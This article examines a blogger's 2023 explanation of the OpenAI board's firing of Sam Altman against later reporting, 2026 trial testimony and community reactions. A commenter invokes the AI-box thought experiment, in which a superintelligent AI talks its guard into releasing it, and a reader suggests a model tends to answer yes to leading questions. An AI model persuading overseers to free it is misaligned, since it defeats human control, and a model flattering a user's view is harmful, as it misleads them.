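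In 2025, Sutskever had little to gain from exaggerating Altman's faults, because he still owned shares in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. He also readily admitted the weaknesses of his memo. He is therefore a fairly credible witness about what he believed in 2023, though some of those beliefs may have been wrong.

### Murati

Mowshowitz gave Murati no motive in the post because nobody outside the company knew how much she had contributed. Hagey wrote that she complained to the board about Altman's management. Brockman reported to her, but went around her to Altman whenever he disagreed with her. After she raised this with Altman, he brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until she said she would not share her feedback with the board.

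She repeated the main complaints in recorded testimony. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she said that Altman told different people opposite things, was "creating chaos" and had undermined her. But she also said that she wanted him to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification for firing him.

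Mowshowitz blames her for much of the board's defeat. He writes that she and Sutskever "came at the king" and then lost their nerve, and that her refusal to back the directors after setting things in motion was "fatal". This assumes that she wanted what Sutskever wanted, but she may have complained about the chief executive without wanting him dismissed. Sutskever thinks he probably showed her the finished memo, but does not definitely remember doing so.

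The directors made matters worse by not telling Murati why they had fired Altman, even as they asked her to replace him. In 2023 Mowshowitz guessed that they kept quiet in public because they feared legal trouble, or feared that their examples would look weak if considered one by one. Hagey later reported that they did so largely to protect Murati as their source. Mowshowitz now points out that this does not explain why they kept the reasons from her.

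By then she was afraid for OpenAI, which she testified was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". When Altman texted her during those days to ask whether things were going in a good or bad direction, she replied, "Sam this is very bad."

### The grounds for the firing

Mowshowitz built his list of possible grounds from public information, so most of it concerns things Altman did openly. The table compares this list with the complaints that have come out since.

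| Subject | Listed in the post, 2023 | Reported or testified to since |
|---|---|---|
| Outside business | A chip company with Saudi money; an AI hardware company | Altman owned OpenAI's startup fund and had not told the board |
| Microsoft | Price cuts and deals that made OpenAI more dependent on it | Altman let Microsoft test GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval, and did not tell the directors |
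| Safety | Probably expanding OpenAI's products despite safety concerns | Altman said that the joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one |
| Honesty | Many small deceptions, without details | The board was not told about ChatGPT in advance; Altman misled Murati about the legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo |
| Management | Rebuilding the staff and culture around fast product launches | Altman set executives against each other |
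| Government | Lobbying to weaken the EU's AI Act | – |

Mowshowitz thought the lobbying was incompatible with OpenAI's charter. He also saw an obvious conflict of interest in a chief executive with no shares in OpenAI starting a hardware company that he could own. These may be good reasons to dismiss someone, but the directors could have known about both without catching Altman in a lie. Most of the later complaints are about things he hid or misrepresented, so they fit the board's statement about candour much better.

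Mowshowitz's best guess at the directors' motive was also the vaguest, that "many small data points" had convinced them they could not trust Altman. Sutskever later described his memo in nearly the same terms, as an attempt to "paint a picture from a large number of small pieces of evidence".

The complaints about the fund, the India test and the three enhancements come from Hagey's article. Al-Sibai, in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, writes that Hagey's account is based on dozens of interviews with insiders. Mowshowitz presumes that Murati was one of those interviewed, so the article and the memo may rely partly on the same source. Sutskever did not speak to Hagey. OpenAI's lawyer read him two of her sentences about him. He confirmed one and denied the other, which said he had expected the employees to cheer. Altman said his ownership of the fund was temporary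 and for tax reasons.

The complaint about ChatGPT has more support. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of the launch on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She repeated this under oath, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. Zilis, also a director at the time, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication. Zilis is close to Musk, but Toner has no such tie.

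The accusation about GPT-4 Turbo is also stronger than it was in the memo. Hagey reported that OpenAI's top lawyer denied giving the advice that Altman attributed to the legal department. According to Futurism, Murati testified that she did not believe Altman had been telling the truth. Mowshowitz thinks that skipping the review was "not crazy" in itself, but that lying about the lawyers' opinion was unacceptable. Schizer, Musk's expert on charities, was asked to assume that the accusation was true, and told the jury that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

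After reading Hagey's article, Mowshowitz wrote that either the directors had a duty to fire Altman or they were lying about what happened. But they could also have honestly believed secondhand accounts that were partly wrong, or the accounts could have been right without obliging them to fire him. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also noted that they had acted without a full inquiry, which fits Sutskever's admission that he had not checked what Murati told him.

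### Altman's answer

Altman rejected the testimony that he was dishonest. When Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, he replied, "I believe so." He said he was unaware of some of the specific accusations and called his removal an "incredible betrayal". He acknowledged "a breakdown of trust" as well as the "misunderstandings", SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

Altman said he was not trying to deceive the board. Because this is a denial of intent, it could be true even if the directors often received false or incomplete information. It is less convincing against Murati's testimony. The three directors who testified against him had all voted to fire him and had a decision to defend, but Murati said under oath that he had deceived her even though she had wanted him to stay.

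The jury did not have to choose between them. It based its verdict of 18 May 2026 on whether Musk had sued in time, and did not decide whether the board was right to fire Altman.

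## How the account was received by rationalists and people in AI safety

The board accused Altman of a lack of candour without giving an example, then said almost nothing for the rest of the crisis. The few times the directors gave reasons, Mowshowitz thought their examples were "so terrible it was worse than staying silent". People trying to understand the firing had to guess, and his post combined the guesses into a full explanation.

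### Why the directors kept quiet

Mowshowitz guessed that the directors stayed silent because they had no single decisive piece of evidence and feared that people would judge ten smaller examples by the weakest one instead of adding them up. Giving details might also have made it harder to settle with Altman.

Hagey's later explanation, that the directors were protecting Murati as their source, fits this guess well. If their best evidence came from her, the examples they could safely publish were probably the weaker ones.

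A LessWrong reader suggested that the directors avoided a public argument with Altman because they expected to lose it, but admitted that this did not fully explain why they also withheld their reasons in private. Another commenter thought the silence was a mistake, because people visibly changed their minds whenever a plausible story about the firing came out, and the board could have helped itself a great deal by confirming one.

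### The safety explanation

While the board kept quiet, many people settled on the safety explanation. Roberts (2023), writing in Fortune on 20 November, mentioned two of them. The technology writer James Ball began a critique of OpenAI's structure with the heading "It all starts with effective altruism". Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that if this was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had just destroyed $80 billion of value. ("Decel" is an insult for people who want to slow AI down.)

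They had some grounds for it. A user in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* pointed out that two of the four remaining directors, Toner and McCauley, had ties to EA. McCauley sat on the board of a British EA charity. Platformer noted that OpenAI's board had always mixed public-benefit and corporate interests, but had arguably moved away from the corporate side after Hoffman left. The board then chose Shear, who favoured slowing AI down.

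On the day Mowshowitz published the post, Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had warned the board about a possible breakthrough called Q*, which offered another possible reason for Altman's firing. A reader soon linked the story in the comments. Gwern later described believing that Q* mattered as one sign that someone had not followed the reporting.

All this makes it likely that some directors were worried about AI, but it is much weaker evidence that they fired Altman because of that worry. Shear had already denied that this was the reason.

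### What Mowshowitz said in 2023 and in 2025

Mowshowitz has become firmer in rejecting the idea that the board fired Altman over safety. In *OpenAI #12* he calls it "a false narrative" and writes that he had reached this conclusion at the time. He goes further in *Ilya's Testimony*, his 4 November 2025 commentary on Sutskever's deposition, where he writes that safety was not the motive, "as I said at the time", and that the firing was "mostly not a fight over AI safety".

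The post itself is less clear. Mowshowitz wrote in 2023 that the outside directors "want a more cautious approach" and might reasonably see many of Altman's actions as "in direct conflict with the mission". He then listed those actions in eight short paragraphs, six of which touch on safety, the race between AI companies or AI regulation. None of the eight describes a specific lie to the board.

In both versions, Altman had lost the directors' trust through his conduct, and the directors were not trying to shut OpenAI down. The versions differ on why the directors cared who controlled the company. In 2023 Mowshowitz thought they wanted to stop Altman from racing ahead without enough caution. By 2025 he had rightly changed his explanation to ordinary business disputes, which is closer to what the directors have said under oath.

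In *OpenAI #12*, Mowshowitz leaves safety one role in the crisis, allowing that worries about EA and AI safety may have motivated *Altman* to try to remove directors. Gwern had drawn attention to a Wall Street Journal report that supports this. According to the report, about two days before the firing, Sutskever saw OpenAI executives write in a Slack channel that the real problem was EA and that the company needed to get rid of its associations with the movement. If that is right, EA helped cause the crisis, but mainly because Altman's side wanted it out of the company.

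### Did Altman's side make scapegoats of EA and AI safety?

In *Ilya's Testimony*, Mowshowitz calls the scapegoating of EA and the wider AI safety movement "a brilliant response". He thinks it buried Altman's misdeeds and helped him remake the board and purge the company of people who would have opposed him. Mowshowitz also quotes Daniel Eth, who thinks Sutskever and Murati led the effort to remove Altman and EA played a minor role.

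There is good evidence that EA received more blame than it deserved. Neither Sutskever nor Murati acted on behalf of EA, and D'Angelo, the third outside director, was not known as a member of the movement. WilmerHale, which had no reason to protect EA, also rejected product safety as the reason for the firing.

The second claim is that Altman and his allies shifted the blame deliberately. Mowshowitz cites no message or witness showing that they planned this. Hagey's article opens with a dinner at which the investor Peter Thiel told Altman that "the EAs" had taken over OpenAI and that the safety people would destroy it. Mowshowitz believes that Thiel said this and probably meant it. But if Altman's friends sincerely believed it, that would explain why they blamed EA, even if they had no strategy. People also had other reasons to suspect EA, including the ties that EA members were pointing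 out on their own forum.

The best case against calling EA a scapegoat came from a reader's comment on *OpenAI #12*. Hagey had reported that Altman misled the directors about what the joint safety board had approved, and the reader thought this made the firing part of a conflict between factions over safety. In the reader's view, Altman had undermined a safety procedure rather than lied about random things, and he had gone after Toner because she cared about that procedure.

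Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, told a director that the early model was unsafe and then lost his place on the project, according to a comment under the 2023 post. A bibliography by Gwern lists Labenz's own account, with a title stating that the board "had not even tried GPT-4" before its early release.

The reader is right that the directors cared partly because the information concerned safety. But a director with no view on AI risk would also object to false reports about which products had passed a required review. The safety explanation also assumes that the directors disagreed with Altman's decisions, while the complaint about the joint safety board was that he hid those decisions. EA is a poor explanation of the firing, though concern about AI helps explain why honesty mattered so much, as in McCauley's case.

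### Readers on LessWrong

Many commenters on the post accepted its main argument. One called it a great synthesis that got a lot right in real time, "at least with the limited information we have". The same reader asked why Mowshowitz had associated Larry Summers with EA, and another found a 2018 podcast on which Summers discussed the movement with Harvard students. Much of the thread then became an argument about whether Summers was fit for the new board.

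Others thought Mowshowitz had trusted his sources too much. One called the post useful speculation that "reads as a reporting of facts". Another distrusted the New York Times article because its lead reporter, Cade Metz, had earlier written what many rationalists considered an unfair profile of the blogger Scott Alexander. A third quoted a passage from *Planecrash*, a long work of fiction popular with rationalists, in which a character complains about a historian who states what a duke was thinking, and wants authors to separate what they observed from what they inferred. The commenter thought Mowshowitz generally did this well, except where he wrote that Altman had started the fight. The commenter seems about right, though Mowshowitz's claim about what Altman had wanted from OpenAI "from the beginning" has the same flaw.

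The commenters also tried to draw lessons about power. One compared the directors' behaviour to a thought experiment well known on LessWrong, in which a superintelligent AI that can only talk persuades its human guard to let it out of a box. This commenter wrote that the directors had "almost behaved as if Sam was already a hostile superintelligent AI" and had shut him down before he could speak. Another recognised the situation from games in which one player is far more persuasive than the others, and found the directors' fear understandable.

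The comparison to an AI in a box may explain why the board told Altman nothing in advance, but not why it lost. An AI in a box has only words, while Altman had employees ready to leave with him and a rich company that had promised to hire them. Other commenters focused on this support. One wrote that it was not enough to have "power cemented in technicalities, board seats, or legal contracts". Another compared the board to the Roman Senate facing Caesar, because rules stop working once enough people are personally loyal to someone who ignores them.

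Some readers concluded that anyone who runs an organisation should learn enough about power-seeking to defend against it. One less hopeful reader argued that people who build AI grow richer as it improves and can share the money with their supporters, while people who want to stop AI gain nothing from it and so become relatively weaker.

### What effective altruists thought they should learn

EA organisations had supported Altman long before Toner and McCauley voted to fire him. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI about $30 million in a deal that included a board seat. In *Sam Altman Open AI Discussion Thread* on the EA Forum, Wei Dai, a well-known contributor to LessWrong, complained that EA had tried to "play politics" with Altman by giving him money and credibility without good reason to trust him, mostly refraining from criticising him, and then launching a surprise attack. Dai was unsure whether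 EA should get better at politics or do less of it and stick to its principles.

Gwern replied that EA had never had much power to use. Altman had helped to set up the structure, voted for the directors and invited Open Philanthropy in, though he could have covered its donation himself. Gwern thought EA had got what control it had of OpenAI because Altman "freely and voluntarily handed it over". He concluded that the board had reasonably assumed Altman's good faith for years, and that by the time Altman changed his mind the directors could have done little.

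Dai disagreed with the last part, arguing that EA could have stayed outside OpenAI and pressed for regulation, or made its support publicly conditional on being free to criticise the company. It could also have asked OpenAI to let current and former employees speak openly, so that the public would have known why the founders of Anthropic left. These suggestions are better than most of the advice about boardroom tactics, because they would have given outsiders reasons to believe the board before it needed their support.

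Scott Alexander, a member of the EA movement, called "the OpenAI board thing" its second biggest disaster, after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a prominent effective altruist and was convicted of fraud in November 2023. In *Against Learning From Dramatic Events*, Alexander pointed out that the two disasters seemed to teach opposite lessons. After FTX, people told effective altruists to call out deceptive chief executives early, insist on strong boards, and stay quiet in a scandal until a lawyer said otherwise. After the firing, people told them not to accuse a chief executive without decisive proof, not to let boards cause disruption, and to tell their side of the story immediately. He concluded that nobody should change their mind much because of a single event. An EA Forum user agreed with the general point but called his summary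 of the criticism "an annoying strawman".

Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* also compares the two cases. Some of Bankman-Fried's employees had lost confidence in him but could not remove him, so they resigned and warned an EA charity whose board he sat on. He remained on that board until 2019. OpenAI's directors could remove a chief executive they no longer trusted, and people blamed EA when they did.

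Alexander wrote that "we screwed up both times", so at least one prominent effective altruist accepted some responsibility for the firing. This counts against the idea that EA was purely a scapegoat. But he was criticizing how the directors handled the firing, and he did not endorse the safety explanation for it.

### A defence of Altman from inside OpenAI

Joshua Achiam wrote a statement called "On Sam Altman" in 2023 and defended Altman again after the deposition came out. He wrote that it "kills" him to see the "tawdry, extreme stuff" people will believe about Altman, whom he considers more virtuous than most. His opinion deserves some weight because he had recently criticised OpenAI's legal tactics in public. Mowshowitz agreed that some people believe false things about Altman but thought the testimony clearly contradicted the praise. Achiam, unlike Mowshowitz, has worked with Altman,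 but the passage Mowshowitz quotes is a general judgment of character and does not address any of the specific accusations.

One user in the EA Forum thread *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors* regretted that people like Achiam, who did good work at OpenAI, seemed to "really dislike EA", and thought the AI safety community could have done more to avoid alienating them.

### How much influence the post had

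There is little evidence that the post itself changed anyone's mind. The Nonlinear Library, which turns rationalist and EA writing into audio, narrated it, so it did circulate in those communities. A year later, LessWrong members voted on which posts from 2023 had lasting value. According to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, LessWrong users wrote 6,264 posts in 2023 and nominated 662 of them. The post is not among the 214 in the ranked list, though posts about current news are at a disadvantage in such a vote. Four other posts by Mowshowitz are on the list, including a review of a book about Bankman-Fried that made the top fifty.

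Gwern reached nearly the same explanation as Mowshowitz on the same day. In a comment under *Facts from a Weekend*, he argued that removing Toner would have let Altman appoint one loyal director after another. The comment links to Mowshowitz, so the two accounts may not be entirely independent, but Gwern argued directly from the New York Times article. Willison quoted a similar passage by Gwern on his blog on 22 November, which helped spread the argument beyond LessWrong. A commenter on another site also argued directly from the article and compared the firing to events at Reddit. The support for that comparison was an old Reddit comment about a scheme to reduce the publisher Condé Nast to a minority shareholder, which ends with the words "JUST KIDDING". Several people drawing the same conclusion from one newspaper article makes the reasoning look natural but adds no new evidence.

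Mowshowitz followed the post with *OpenAI: Altman Returns*, *OpenAI: Leaks Confirm the Story* and *OpenAI: The Board Expands*, and he recommended the whole series to new readers in *OpenAI #12*. *OpenAI #12* appeared in LessWrong's audio feed for curated posts and those with at least 125 karma, the site's measure of votes. In it, he wrote that Hagey had confirmed his story and that anonymous sources, whom readers cannot check, had told him it was "centrally true". He also pasted Hagey's article into the AI model Claude and got the response that the firing was justified if the reporting was accurate. One reader objected that any question like that would probably get a yes from a model.

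Some readers congratulated Mowshowitz on being right earlier than the newspapers. Those who said they had changed their minds were reacting to the new facts, and they moved in different directions. The reader who wrote about the joint safety board became more inclined to see a conflict between factions. Another, commenting under *Ilya's Testimony*, decided the affair now looked like "a typical 'cofounder breakup'".

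Attitudes towards OpenAI hardened among people in AI safety. A LessWrong commenter thought that Open Philanthropy no longer minded if people criticised OpenAI, since the firing had already ruined the relationship between the two organisations. In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, another LessWrong user asked the EA careers organisation to stop advertising jobs at OpenAI, citing its "manipulativeness, recklessness, and failure to prioritize meaningful existential safety work". Mowshowitz would agree with much of that, but by then people had many other reasons to think so, including the non-disparagement agreements that OpenAI had pressured departing employees to sign.
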